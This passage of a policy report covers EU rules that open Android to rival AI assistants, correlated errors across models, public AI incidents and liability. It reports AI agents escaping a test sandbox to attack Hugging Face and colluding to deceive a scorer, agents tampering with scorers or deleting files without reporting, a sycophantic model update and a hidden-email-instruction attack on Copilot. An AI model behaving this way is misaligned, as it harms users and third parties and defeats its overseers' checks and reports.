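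It is uncertain how much usage data would add to the leading assistant's advantage. Allcott and colleagues estimated that access to all of Google's data would improve Bing's search results only a little. Assistants might learn more from their users than search engines do, particularly by seeing whether a booking went through, but Scott Morton does not measure this.

She also expects the order to draw AI companies and investment to Europe. The order should make Europe a more attractive market to sell in, but it gives founders little reason to move there, because developers will get the same access to phones in Europe wherever they are based.

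### Whether Google has too much discretion

Ribera Martínez supports the aim of equal access but thinks the Commission gave up too much of it between April and July. The five features that may need certification let an assistant understand what a user is doing and act on it. They are also the most valuable to a competitor, and a rival can't match Gemini on them until Google or a certifier approves it.

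She contrasts this with the Commission's March 2025 decision on Apple, which concerned devices that connect to an iPhone, such as headphones and watches. In that decision, the Commission said a gatekeeper could not choose which companies benefit from interoperability. It also read narrowly the exception in Article 6(7), which allows "strictly necessary and proportionate" measures to protect the integrity of the system. The Commission found that lawmakers had considered adding security and data protection as grounds and rejected them. It also found that a gatekeeper's distrust of other companies did not justify restrictions, because outsiders cannot verify it. Yet several of the new conditions, such as whether a developer keeps up with emerging threats, come close to a test of whether Google trusts the developer.

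She thinks the most likely explanation is that the Commission considers AI agents riskier than headphones. That distinction seems sensible, since a faulty agent could delete all of someone's email. The risk justifies a test, but it doesn't follow that the company with the most to lose from the applicants should run it.

Ribera Martínez's criticism is strongest on suspension. The decision doesn't specify how much evidence Google needs to suspend an assistant, and she points out that Google's existing system for disabling harmful apps has wrongly flagged safe ones. A new assistant could lose many of its users after a week without access. But Google needs some way to act quickly, because an assistant that has started leaking messages can't be left running during a legal dispute. An independent review within a few days would reduce the risk of abuse without slowing the first response.

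Outsiders will also see less of how Google complies. The draft would have required Google to supply public versions of all its progress reports. The final decision requires a public version only of the final report on each feature, unless the Commission asks for others. Developers who know the system well will therefore have less chance to spot problems, leaving more of that work to the Commission.

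That work has become harder too. For several features, the draft required Google to open particular *application programming interfaces* (APIs), the documented commands through which one program uses another. The final decision more often requires that rivals be able to achieve the same result. Anyone can check whether an API exists and works as documented, but proving that a rival's assistant works as well as Gemini takes extensive testing. Ribera Martínez doesn't mention that the new wording also prevents Google from complying with an API that works badly.

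Numerical performance requirements would make either approach easier to enforce. According to an earlier commentary on the Wolters Kluwer blog, the Commission had set Apple explicit limits for delay and bandwidth on one wireless feature, but the Android draft set no measurable performance level for wake words.

### Google's security objections and its appeal

Google argues that the order removes an existing protection. In *The DMA should not undercut security & privacy for Europeans*, it says assistants already use Android's capabilities safely because phone makers help vet them. MLex's *Google warns of privacy threats in EU's move* (2026) reports that Google said in August that access to microphones, cameras, screens and device controls should still depend on vetting and certification by Google and the phone makers.

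The certification regime gives Google much of this for the five restricted features. Google's objection is stronger for ambient data, because any app, whatever its purpose, can request the same live access to the microphone, camera and screen that Google's services have, without a certificate. Google asked the Commission to restrict this access too. Bologa reports that the Commission refused because rivals need only the access Google has, but left Google free to ask again.

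That answers the concern about competition well, but the concern about security less well. Google is one company with a large security team, whereas the order opens the same access to any number of companies, some of which will be careless or dishonest. Users still have to consent, and EU privacy and cybersecurity laws still apply to whoever gets the data. But users who understand why an assistant needs to listen may not know whether its developer can keep the recordings safe.

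Google also objects to the opt-out, calling such loopholes "a gift to scammers". A caller posing as a bank employee might persuade someone to install a fake assistant, turn off the certification requirement and approve every request. Google quotes Ashwini Rao, who runs the company Eydle, on "consent fatigue", in which people stop reading permission requests because an assistant carrying out long tasks has to make so many. Scammers already talk people into granting Android's accessibility permissions, which can let an app read the screen and press buttons, so the opt-out would add to an existing danger. Without it, however, Google and its certifiers would decide which assistants people can fully use on their own phones. A waiting period before the opt-out takes effect might stop some scams, since scammers usually rely on rushing their victims.

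Google and Apple have a commercial interest in these objections, and an article in Tech Policy Press describes them as the core of a months-long lobbying campaign. Bologa responds that the companies' motive doesn't determine whether a danger is real, and that regulators should examine the safeguards on Google's own assistant just as closely. Teresa Ribera, the EU's competition chief, told reporters that consumers could be "absolutely reassured" about their data (Hirst, 2026, *Consumers need not fear Google’s DMA privacy claims, EU’s Ribera says*). Her assurance was too strong, because the certification terms had not yet been written.

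The Commission's solution resembles an earlier proposal from a critic of its draft. EPICENTER's *The DMA Compliance Trap* (2026), a briefing from a network of free-market think tanks, recommended opening ordinary access to every app and limiting deep system access to apps certified under the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for digital products. That plan would have used a standard set by public law, whereas the July decision has Google draft the standard.

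Google asked the EU's General Court on 28 September 2026 to annul the Android decision in whole or in part, according to Digital Policy Alert. It is also challenging the companion order to share search data. Oliver Bethell, Google's senior director for competition, said the decisions would "weaken vital security protections on Android", as quoted in Hürriyet Daily News' *Google appeals against EU order to share data*.

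Google has also asked the court to suspend an order while the case continues. According to The News International's *Google challenges EU ruling that could open its search services to rivals* (2026), a Google spokesperson tied that request to the search data, where the company sees a risk of serious harm to privacy. This doesn't prove that Google considers the Android risks minor, because the deadline to start sharing search data comes first, in January 2027, and Google has until August to open Android. The appeal, still pending in early December 2026, doesn't by itself suspend the Android decision, so Google still has to publish its draft certification terms by 1 February.

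### Why EU iPhones don't have Siri AI

Apple responded to Article 6(7) by announcing on 8 June 2026 that its new assistant, Siri AI, would not come to iPhones and iPads in the EU with iOS 27 and iPadOS 27. It blamed the Digital Markets Act. MacRumors' *EU Orders Google to Give Rival AI Apps the Same Android Access* (2026) observes that Apple had tried to reach an agreement with regulators before launching, whereas Google put Gemini into Android first and dealt with the consequences later.

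The law allows both approaches because it requires equal treatment. A gatekeeper must share the functions its own services use, so it can comply by opening them to everyone or by not using them itself. Google's assistant was already on European phones, so Google had functions to share, while Apple could still choose to wait.

The Commission responds that Apple may offer Siri AI in Europe if it lets rivals interoperate with iOS, according to press reports that Scott Morton cites. On this view, the law doesn't ban Siri AI, and Apple has chosen not to offer it there. Apple could object that launching on terms it considers unsafe is not a real option.

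Apple (2026) had raised similar concerns in May, when it opposed the Commission's draft measures for Android. It warned that assistants could record people by accident after mishearing a wake word, and that giving outside companies access to data and control of apps would create risks. It also argued that the measures conflict with the EU's cyber-security rules.

Scott Morton thinks these arguments fail because people who ask an assistant to read their email want it to have that access, Apple could set standards for the companies that apply, and it has already let Google supply AI for the iPhone. The comparison with Google is her weakest argument. Apple says Siri AI's requests stay within its Private Cloud Compute system, where neither Apple nor Google can read them, and a rival that used its own servers would not offer the same protection. Standards are a better answer, since Apple could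 set conditions on how rivals handle data, much as Google may now do on Android.

She makes a stronger case that Apple can't avoid Article 6(7) by using another company's model. Apple decides what Siri can do on an iPhone, whoever trained the model behind it. If Siri AI can read the screen and act in apps, rivals have a claim to the same functions.

For now, iPhone owners in the EU can use ChatGPT or Gemini as ordinary apps, but they get neither Apple's more capable assistant, Siri AI, nor rivals with equal access. Because they don't have Siri AI, they also avoid any flaws in it. Scott Morton expects Apple to give way if Android phones offer a choice of capable assistants and customers start leaving the iPhone. About 60 per cent of mobile users in the EU already have Android.

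### Rival chatbots on WhatsApp

Control of a popular messaging app can have a similar effect. Until January 2026, people could message ChatGPT or Copilot in WhatsApp as they would any other contact. The developers offered the assistants there through WhatsApp's business service, a paid connection that lets companies exchange messages with customers.

In October 2025 Meta changed WhatsApp's terms to exclude companies whose main product there is a general-purpose AI assistant. An airline can still use a chatbot to answer questions about luggage, but OpenAI could no longer offer ChatGPT on WhatsApp after 15 January 2026. Meta's own assistant, Meta AI, stayed in the app. Meta said the excluded assistants strained a system it had built for customer service, and that people could find them elsewhere.

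Article 6(7) covers operating systems and virtual assistants, so it doesn't settle this dispute. Competition authorities turned to the older ban on abusing a dominant position:

- **Italy.** The competition authority began investigating in July 2025 over Meta's placement of Meta AI in WhatsApp, and added the new terms in November. In December it ordered Meta to suspend them for rival assistants while it completed the case.
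- **European Union.** The Commission opened its own investigation on 4 December 2025, covering the European Economic Area except Italy. In February 2026 it told Meta that it intended to order temporary access, having reached the preliminary view that the exclusion broke the law.
- **Brazil.** The competition authority, CADE, ordered Meta in January 2026 to suspend the terms during its investigation. Meta exempted Brazilian phone numbers from the ban and contested the order.

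In March 2026, Meta offered to let rival assistants back into WhatsApp in Europe for 12 months if they paid for each message, and it made a similar offer in Brazil. None of the three authorities had reached a final decision by then.

A fee for each message can keep a chatbot out almost as well as a ban. An airline may send three messages about a delayed flight, while an assistant may send 20 replies in an evening to someone planning a holiday. If each message cost a hypothetical five cents, a user who received 20 replies a day would cost the developer €30 a month, which is hard to recover from people who use the assistant for free. Meta doesn't have to charge itself this fee for Meta AI. On Android, by contrast, the Commission has ruled out any charge for access.

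The orders in Italy and Brazil restored access without a safety test like the one Google may apply. The risks are smaller on WhatsApp, because a chatbot on its business service receives what users send it and can't read their other conversations or operate their phones. It can still give bad advice, and neither the WhatsApp orders nor the Android certificate deals with that.

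## What happens when a widely installed model has a flaw

A certificate like the one Google may require on Android can show that an assistant withstood a particular set of attacks, but not that the model has no rare faults. A fault too rare to turn up in a test of ordinary size can still harm thousands of people a day once a phone maker or search engine gives the model to all its users.

### Rare faults and small tests

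Suppose an assistant gives dangerous advice in one conversation out of every 100,000, and its developer tries it on 10,000 conversations before release. The chance of seeing at least one failure is

1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^10,000 ≈ 9.5%

The developer will most likely see a perfect result. If people then have 500 million conversations a day with the assistant, about 5,000 of them will contain the dangerous advice.

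If a model passes all 10,000 test conversations, its developer can be 95 per cent confident only that the failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000. At 500 million conversations a day, that would still allow up to about 150,000 failures daily. To have a 95 per cent chance of catching a fault that occurs once in 100,000 conversations, the developer would need about 300,000 test conversations, which is fewer than users have in a minute.

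Testers are much more likely to find a flaw when they know where to look. Suppose the dangerous advice concerns a single medicine that comes up in one conversation in 1,000, and the assistant gets it wrong 1 per cent of the time. The overall rate is still one in 100,000, but 300 questions about that medicine would give testers a 95 per cent chance of finding the fault, provided somebody thought to test that medicine in the first place.

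After release, developers depend partly on users to report faults. If one in 1,000 people who receive the dangerous advice reports it, the first report will arrive after about five hours on average. For a small competitor with the same fault and 500,000 conversations a day, it would take about 200 days. Developers would learn of the larger assistant's fault sooner, but in both cases about 1,000 people would already have received the advice.

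The number of users matters more once the developer knows about the flaw. If fixing it takes a week, the large assistant will give the dangerous advice another 35,000 times and the small one another 35 times. This difference is one reason to release a model to a small share of users first.

### One assistant or ten

These figures depend on *scale*, the number of people who use assistants. *Concentration*, how much those people rely on the same assistant, has a different effect.

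Suppose 100 million people either all use one assistant or are split among ten, with 10 million users each. Each assistant has a 1 per cent chance per year of a fault that harms all its users, and faults in the ten occur independently.

| In a given year | One assistant | Ten assistants |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of people harmed | 1 million | 1 million |
| Chance that anyone is harmed | 1% | 9.6% |
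| Chance that at least 20 million are harmed | 1% | 0.4% |
| Chance that all 100 million are harmed | 1% | 1 in 10^20 |

Dividing people among ten assistants makes failures more frequent but smaller, and leaves the average number of victims unchanged. If each victim loses a holiday because the assistant misread a date, a million lost holidays are about equally bad whether they come from one large failure or many smaller ones.

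Concentration increases the average harm when harm grows faster than the number of victims. A hospital can treat ten extra patients who took the wrong dose of a medicine, but 1,000 in one night would also delay care for everyone else. If harm rose with the square of the number of victims, the single assistant would do about nine times as much harm on average as the ten combined.

Concentration also matters when people have no independent way to check an answer. Google recommends using Google Search to check Gemini's answers. According to Papanikolopoulos (2026), in *Google Gemini 4 Hydrogen Launches with Faster AI and Smarter Search*, Search is getting the same model as the Gemini app, Gemini 4 Hydrogen. Someone who reads only the AI answer in Search may therefore be asking the same model twice. Opening the web pages linked from that answer is a better check.

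A single assistant does have an advantage in finding and repairing faults. In the dangerous-advice example, the 500 million daily conversations could instead be divided equally among ten assistants, each with its own fault of the same frequency. Each fault would reach about 1,000 people before the first report and another 3,500 during a week of repairs, for a total of 45,000 people across all ten. A single assistant's fault would reach 1,000 people before the report and 35,000 during the repair, or 36,000 in total. Concentration reduces the harm by a fifth here because users have to discover only one fault. The advantage grows if repairs are quick and shrinks if they are slow.

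For everyday errors, a single well-maintained assistant may be no worse than ten. The case against concentration is mainly about rare disasters, and it depends on the ten assistants failing at different times.

### When different models make the same mistake

Assistants from different companies learn from many of the same web pages and use similar training methods, so they may share some flaws. Suppose each of ten assistants has a 1 per cent chance of failing in a given year. If their failures were independent, the chance of all ten failing in the same year would be 1 in 10^20. If just 1 per cent of each assistant's risk came from a cause that all ten share, they would all fail together about once in 10,000 years. Adding an eleventh assistant would not reduce the risk from that shared cause.

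Researchers call dependence on the same model *algorithmic monoculture*. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarises theoretical work from 2021 in which Kleinberg and Raghavan showed that a shared scoring rule can look best to each organisation that uses it and still leave society worse off than separate, less precise judgments would. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) explains that later researchers extended the concern to products built on a common model. Siri AI and Gemini may be such products, in which case an iPhone owner who checks Siri AI's answer with Gemini could get the same mistake from both.

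Models with different origins also share mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average. Random choice among the three wrong options would give 33 per cent. In a larger set of 349 models, where most questions had ten options, models that were both wrong agreed 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent expected from random choice.

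In the set of 71 models, sharing a developer raised agreement by only about 2 percentage points. Accuracy mattered more. Two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed on their errors about 13 points more often than two average models. This weakens the safety case for dividing users among the best assistants, because their remaining errors are the most alike. But they also make fewer errors, so the total number of shared errors may still fall.

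Random guessing is a low baseline for agreement. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so even two people who had never met would pick the same wrong answer more than a third of the time. Jo (2026) argues in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that any measure of excess agreement depends on how one defines independence and on which models and questions one compares. The 60 per cent figure therefore shows that models share errors, but it can't be converted into a probability that ten assistants will fail in the same week.

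Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each employer used a model to rank the same applicants for the same job and interviewed the top quarter. When 20 employers all used one model, 75 per cent of applicants got no interview anywhere. That share fell to about 20 per cent when each employer picked one of 20 models at random, but it would have been only 0.3 per cent if the employers had ranked applicants at random, independently of one another. Some of the 20 per cent were presumably unsuitable, and good judges would also have agreed to reject them.

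Asking the same model several times helps very little. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), agents answered 50 yes-or-no questions, and the errors of agents that ran the same model had an average correlation of 0.68 (0 means unrelated and 1 means identical). The number of independent forecasters that a group is worth is

N / [1 + (N − 1)ρ]

where N is the number of agents and ρ is the correlation between their errors. For ten agents, this gives 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.68), or about 1.4. As a group, the ten were right 67.6 per cent of the time, no better than one agent alone at 70.2 per cent.

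Models can also agree too much when all their answers are correct. In *Many Solutions, One Answer*, Hou and Tang (2026) gave models puzzles with two to six correct solutions, such as assigning five items to five places under a list of restrictions. Each model gave one of the solutions far more often than chance would predict. Pairs of models from different families had the same most frequent answer on 63 to 81 per cent of the abstract puzzles and 66 to 77 per cent of the puzzles in ordinary language. If one model in each pair had chosen at random, the two would have matched on about 30 per cent of the abstract puzzles and 39 per cent of the ordinary-language ones.

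The models behaved roughly as if they started with the item that had the fewest possible places, tried the places in the order listed, and stopped at the first solution that worked. Reversing the order of the places often changed the solution they gave most often, as this rule predicted. The models could still produce the other solutions if extra clues ruled out their usual one.

If millions of people ask for a quiet time to visit a clinic and their assistants all pick the first suitable slot on the list, that slot will no longer be quiet, even though it would have been a correct answer for any one of them. Changing the default assistant might not help, because a competitor's model may choose the same slot. Shuffling the list before giving it to the model could help, and a distributor could do this without retraining the model. In the abstract puzzles, randomizing the presentation or giving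 the model a random search order made the answers considerably more varied and lowered the share of correct answers by at most 3 percentage points.

Hou and Tang tested four freely downloadable models. None was a default assistant, and the smallest was tiny by current standards. They studied choices among correct answers, so their results are only indirect evidence about shared faults. Together with the work on shared errors, these results make it unreasonable to assume that ten assistants would fail independently. But nobody has measured how often widely used assistants develop the same dangerous fault at the same time.

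### Faults that reached the public

Between December 2024 and January 2026, five faults became public in assistants or AI features that were built into popular products or had hundreds of millions of users.

| Fault | People exposed | Who raised it | Time to repair | Who bore the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False news summaries on iPhones, December 2024 | Owners of recent iPhones who had turned on Apple Intelligence | The BBC | About six weeks | Misinformed readers and news organisations |
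| Hidden-instruction flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, reported in January 2025 | Organisations that used Copilot | Security researchers | Several months | No known victims |
| Over-agreeable GPT-4o, April 2025 | Up to about 500 million weekly ChatGPT users | Users | About five days | Users who acted on bad encouragement |
| Sexualised images by Grok on X, from late December 2025 | Anyone with a photograph on X | People in the photographs, other users and journalists | About three weeks for the main restrictions | People in the photographs |
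| Wrong health answers in Google Search, January 2026 | People who searched for the topics concerned | *The Guardian* | Nine days for some answers | Patients who relied on them; nobody has counted them |

Apple's feature condensed several notifications into one line. In December 2024 it falsely summarized BBC headlines as saying that a man charged with murder had shot himself, and displayed the summary beside the BBC's logo. The BBC complained on 13 December. Apple removed the summaries for news apps from a test version of its software on 16 January 2025 and from the public version on 27 January, which owners then had to install. Readers would naturally have blamed the BBC, although it had not chosen the model and could not correct its summaries.

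OpenAI could quickly withdraw a flawed update to GPT-4o because the model runs on its own servers. The update, which it finished releasing on 25 April 2025, made ChatGPT flatter people and endorse their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. Users posted examples over the weekend, OpenAI began to restore the previous version on 28 April, and free users had it back the next day. According to OpenAI, its standard tests and a trial with a small share of users had looked good, but some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. The company had no specific test for excessive agreement and went ahead with the release. A larger test of the same kind would not have prevented this, because the behaviour was already common. ChatGPT is not the preset assistant on most devices, but an update to one that is would reach its users just as quickly.

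*The Guardian* reported on 2 January 2026 that Google's AI Overviews had advised people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat foods, the opposite of what specialists recommend. Other answers gave normal ranges for liver tests without accounting for a patient's age or sex, which could lead someone seriously ill to think they were healthy. By 11 January, Google had stopped showing AI answers for some of the liver searches, but slightly different wording still produced them. Removing the answer to one question is quick but doesn't fix the model.

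AI Overviews had about 2 billion monthly users at the time, but only a small fraction of them would have asked about liver tests. The number of users is an upper limit on how many people a fault can harm, and when the fault is in one medical topic, the number harmed is far lower. That number is also much harder to find out, because a patient who eats the wrong diet has no reason to suspect the search engine.

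The harm from Grok fell largely on people who had not used it and could not have avoided the harm by choosing a different assistant. X had made it easy to edit other people's photographs with Grok, and users asked it to undress the women in them. Extrapolating from a sample, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including some 23,000 that appeared to show children. The total includes pictures of people in swimwear, so the harm varied widely. X limited image generation to paying users on 9 January and announced stricter blocks for everyone on 14 January.

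Researchers at Aim Security showed that text hidden in an email could lead Microsoft's Copilot to disclose an organisation's private information, even if the recipient clicked on nothing. They told Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers before it became public in June, so customers had nothing to install. The company knew of no attack that had used the flaw. This single repair protected every customer at once, but they had all remained exposed for months while Microsoft worked on it.

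Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes a failure in July 2026 in which OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test escaped from their closed environment and attacked Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from each other exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board, looking for ways to deceive the test's automatic scorer. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI confirmed its part in it five days later. These agents were not anyone's default assistant, but Hugging Face, like the BBC, was harmed by a model it had not deployed.

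Each of the five earlier faults affected one company's product. Other chatbots did not start flattering users in the same week as ChatGPT, and other social networks did not start producing undressed images of their users. This is some evidence that competing assistants provide protection against faults that come from a company's own updates and product decisions. Different models are more likely to give the same wrong medical answers, since they may have learned them from the same sources. Five cases are too few to be sure, and journalists are more likely to notice a strange headline than a wrong but believable dose.

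### Which model people get

Testers publish results for a named model, but the company behind an assistant decides which model answers and can change it at any time.

The security company Gray Swan launched a public record of its safety tests on 1 December 2026. One test measures how often an agent cheats on ordinary tasks, for instance by tampering with the scorer or crossing a boundary it should respect. Faisal gives the example of an agent that was supposed to free up storage space and deleted a large file another team was still using, without reporting it. Gray Swan tests each model on 25 scenarios and runs each variant five times.

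Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives a cheating rate of 8.0 per cent for Gemini 4 Neon, which Google released on 18 November. Gemini 3.8 Flash, a faster and cheaper model, cheated in 62.8 per cent of runs, the worst result of the 20 models tested. The model card for 3.8 Flash, the developer's description of the model and its tests, lists the Gemini app and AI Mode in Google Search among the places where it was available (Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026)). A person who chose Gemini because of Neon's result could therefore have been using a model that cheated almost eight times as often.

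That comparison exaggerates the present difference, because the two models belong to different generations. On 12 November, Google (2026) announced Gemini 4 Hydrogen for Search worldwide. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 describes Hydrogen as the successor to 3.8 Flash in *谷歌新Gemini 4，跑分超Argon，搜索引擎上免费用* (2026). Gray Swan found that Hydrogen cheated in 18.6 per cent of runs, more than twice Neon's rate but less than a third of 3.8 Flash's 62.8 per cent. The margins of error are wide. For Claude Opus 5.5, which cheated in 4.1 per cent of runs, the range is 1.2 to 7.8 per cent. Hydrogen's improvement over 3.8 Flash is too large to be chance, but the gap between Hydrogen and Neon is less certain.

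The everyday model is not always the weaker one. Another Gemini 4 model cheated slightly more often than Hydrogen, in 19.5 per cent of runs. 机器之心 reports that Hydrogen scored 51 at its standard setting and 54 at its highest on a general ability index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, ahead of the larger Gemini 4 Argon at 50. Models can also rank differently from one hazard to another. Google's newest models were among the best at resisting hidden instructions, to which Copilot was vulnerable.

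A high cheating rate matters most when an assistant acts for someone. An assistant asked to book a tour for six could book only four places and report that everything is arranged, whereas a question about the capital of Peru gives it little opportunity to cheat. Default assistants are taking on more tasks like booking, so the test is relevant to them, even though its office and programming tasks differ from what most phone owners ask for. Gray Swan also sells private tests to AI developers, but says it pays for the public ones itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest.

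The five automated safety results on Google's own model card for 3.8 Flash cover harmful content, tone and unnecessary refusals, but not cheating on tasks. Most were close to those of the previous model, 3.7 Flash, but safety in languages other than English was 5.4 percentage points worse. Google DeepMind reviewed the flagged answers by hand and found that nearly all were either false alarms or not egregious. That is reassuring about the worst content, but testers who use only English would miss a decline that affects only other languages.

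Google DeepMind relied on its earlier tests of 3.7 Flash for the most dangerous capabilities because it judged that the new model had no meaningful new abilities in those areas. Reusing tests saves work when two versions are nearly the same, but small changes could add up over several versions, even if each version looks harmless compared with the one before.

Google also changes its everyday models often. Gemini 3 Flash became the default in the Gemini app for all users when it launched in December 2025, according to Google's *Gemini 3 Flash*. In May 2026, Willison noted in *Gemini 3.5 Flash* that Google was putting that newer model into many of its free consumer products at once. By November, 3.6 Flash, 3.8 Flash and Hydrogen had followed in the app. Gray Swan published its result for 3.8 Flash about three weeks after Google announced that model's successor, too late to warn most of the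 people who had used 3.8 Flash.

Two people who open the same app on the same day can get different models. 9to5Google reported in May that the Gemini app automatically moves users who reach a limit to a lighter model. Google limited free accounts to Flash-Lite in October, and none of the cheating rates above are for that model. 机器之心 describes the new model, Hydrogen, as available to everyone, so it may have replaced Flash-Lite since then. Hydrogen has four settings for how long it works on a problem, and its results at a high setting may not hold if a company chooses a lower one to save time or money.

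The surest way to test a default assistant is to use it as most people do, with a free account on an ordinary phone and in several languages, and to repeat the tests whenever the company changes the model. Outside testers can already run these tests, but to repeat them at the right time they need to know when the model has changed, and the phone may show only the name Gemini.

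## Who pays when a default assistant causes harm

People who act on an assistant's bad advice may not know which model gave it, because a company can change the model without telling anyone. Depending on the law, they may have to bear the loss or be able to recover it from the company that trained the model or the one that put it on their phone. For products sold after 9 December 2026, EU rules will let people claim compensation for physical injury from either company. Those rules mostly don't cover lost money or damaged reputations. US courts have not settled whether a chatbot is a product.

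### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that accident law should minimise the combined cost of accidents and their prevention. One way is to make the *cheapest cost avoider*, the party that can prevent the accident at the lowest cost, pay for the harm. That party then has a reason to take every precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents.

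Suppose an assistant with 10 million users sometimes gives the wrong dose of a medicine, and this does €20 million of harm a year.

| Who acts | Precaution | Cost of precaution | Remaining harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | None | €0 | €20 million | €20 million |
| Model developer | Tests and retrains the model | €1 million | €2 million | €3 million |
| Distributor | Sends questions about doses to a medicines database | €3 million | €6 million | €9 million |
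| Users | Check each dose with a pharmacist | €50 million | €4 million | €54 million |

The users' figure assumes that each user asks the assistant about six doses a year, spends five minutes checking each one, and values their time at €10 an hour. In this example the developer should bear the loss. Leaving it with users wouldn't make them careful, because checking would take each user €5 worth of time a year to avoid an average loss of €1.60.

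In real cases, responsibility depends on what each party can know and change. The developer knows how it trained and tested the model, can compare failures across all its users, and can often replace the model overnight. It may also be able to act on a single user's account. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* reports that in April 2026 a California judge ordered OpenAI to keep an alleged stalker's account locked and to give his chat logs to the lawyers of the woman who had sued. A phone maker that had only preinstalled ChatGPT probably could not have locked the account or provided the logs.

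A distributor usually can't inspect how an assistant was trained, but it can test the assistant before choosing it, limit what it can do on the device, and change suppliers. Users know things that neither company does, such as their allergies or the week they want to travel. A user can catch a misread date in a few seconds by checking the confirmation page, so the user may be the one who can most easily prevent that loss, but the same user has no easy way to notice a wrong dose.

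Courts would struggle to calculate these costs in every case. In 1972, Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff proposed an easier test, in which courts decide who is best placed to compare the cost of accidents with the cost of avoiding them, and to act on the result. Users of a default assistant will rarely fit that description, since many never considered which assistant to use.

Holding the wrong company liable matters less than leaving the loss with the person harmed. If the law makes Samsung pay for a fault that Google can fix more cheaply, the two companies can agree that Google will reimburse Samsung. A phone owner can't negotiate with either company, and a stranger whom the assistant defames has no contract with them.

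### What the contracts leave with users

Under the companies' consumer terms, users bear most of the loss. The companies limit what they will pay and warn that answers may be wrong. The limits below come from US terms in force in 2025.

| Company | Warning to users | Limit on what a consumer can recover |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Don't rely on its services for medical, legal or financial advice | $200, or 12 months' fees if higher |
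| Apple | Check important information | $250 under the iPhone software licence |
| Microsoft | Copilot is for entertainment and may make mistakes | One month's fee, or $10 for a free service |
| Meta | AI answers may be inaccurate | $100, or 12 months' payments if higher |
| OpenAI | Don't treat answers as the only source of truth | $100, or 12 months' payments if higher |

If Gemini booked a $6,000 tour for the wrong week, a user with a free account could recover no more than $200 from Google under these terms. To recover anything, the user would have to show that Google had broken a promise or a legal duty, and Google promises very little about accuracy in the terms.

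The limits apply only as far as the law allows. Apple's licence makes an exception for personal injury where the law requires one, and people who never accepted the terms aren't bound by them. The terms are therefore most effective against claims from users who have only lost money, which product liability law also tends to exclude.

Business customers get better terms for copyright claims. Since 2023 Microsoft, Google and OpenAI have offered many of them an *indemnity*, a promise to cover the cost of certain legal claims. If someone sues a customer because the AI's output infringes copyright, the developer will defend the case and pay, provided the customer has followed conditions such as leaving the safety filters on. These promises don't cover harms such as a patient taking the wrong dose. A travel agency that gives customers bad advice from a model may have to compensate them, and its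 contract with the developer may limit how much it can recover.

Banks that offer AI agents can use their terms in the same way. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan makes the client bear losses caused by its AI agent. Businesses can't count on insurance to cover such losses either, because Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026.

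Little is known about how distributors and developers divide liability. Apple and Google didn't mention it in their joint statement on Siri, and the court evidence about Samsung's Gemini contract concerned payment and contract length. Google pays Samsung for the default position, so if Samsung expected to pay injured customers, it could ask Google for a higher fee or an indemnity. An indemnity would give Google more reason to fix the model, but a higher fixed fee would not, because Google would pay the same however many people the model harmed.

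### What the EU's new law covers

Since 1985 EU law has made manufacturers pay for injuries their defective products cause, even if nobody was careless. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) extends this rule to software, including AI systems. It applies whether the software runs on a phone or in a data centre, and whether or not the user pays for it.

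An injured person has to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. A product is *defective* if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts judge this by what the general public can expect, and they take foreseeable carelessness into account. A company therefore can't excuse a dangerous assistant simply by warning that it makes mistakes.

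A product isn't defective just because a better one exists. Google's stronger Gemini models for paying subscribers don't by themselves make the free model defective, although a test comparing the two might help show what safety was possible.

The directive covers death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm. It also covers property damage and data loss, but excludes property used only for work and any data used for work. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026), written for small software businesses in Austria, explains that the old €500 deduction for property damage disappears.

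Proving a defect in a model would normally be difficult for someone with no access to it. Once a claimant has presented a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. The court must presume that the product was defective if:

- the company fails to disclose evidence as ordered;
- the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of injury; or
- an obvious malfunction caused the damage during ordinary use.

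If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely. One example in the directive is a claimant who would otherwise have to explain how an AI system works internally. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

A court may also find a product defective because it belongs to the same production series as one already proven defective. The directive's drafters had medical devices in mind, but users of the same model version could make a similar argument. One successful claim over a widely used model might then help thousands of people, if they can show which version they used.

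A company can disclose only the evidence it has, and Apple's servers don't keep users' requests to Siri AI.

The new rules apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and EU countries must adopt them in national law by that date, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. Januschewsky reports that five days before the deadline, Austria's government had not yet sent a bill to parliament. A directive can't by itself give one private party a claim against another, so people injured in a country that misses the deadline may have to rely on the old law for a while.

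Most phones now in use fall under the 1985 rules, and lawyers disagree about whether those cover software. An update can bring an older product under the new rules if it changes the product substantially and creates a new or greater danger. Replacing a model with a slightly better one would probably not be enough. An update that let an assistant make payments for the first time might be enough, unless the manufacturer had foreseen this in its original risk assessment.

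### An injury from preinstalled Gemini

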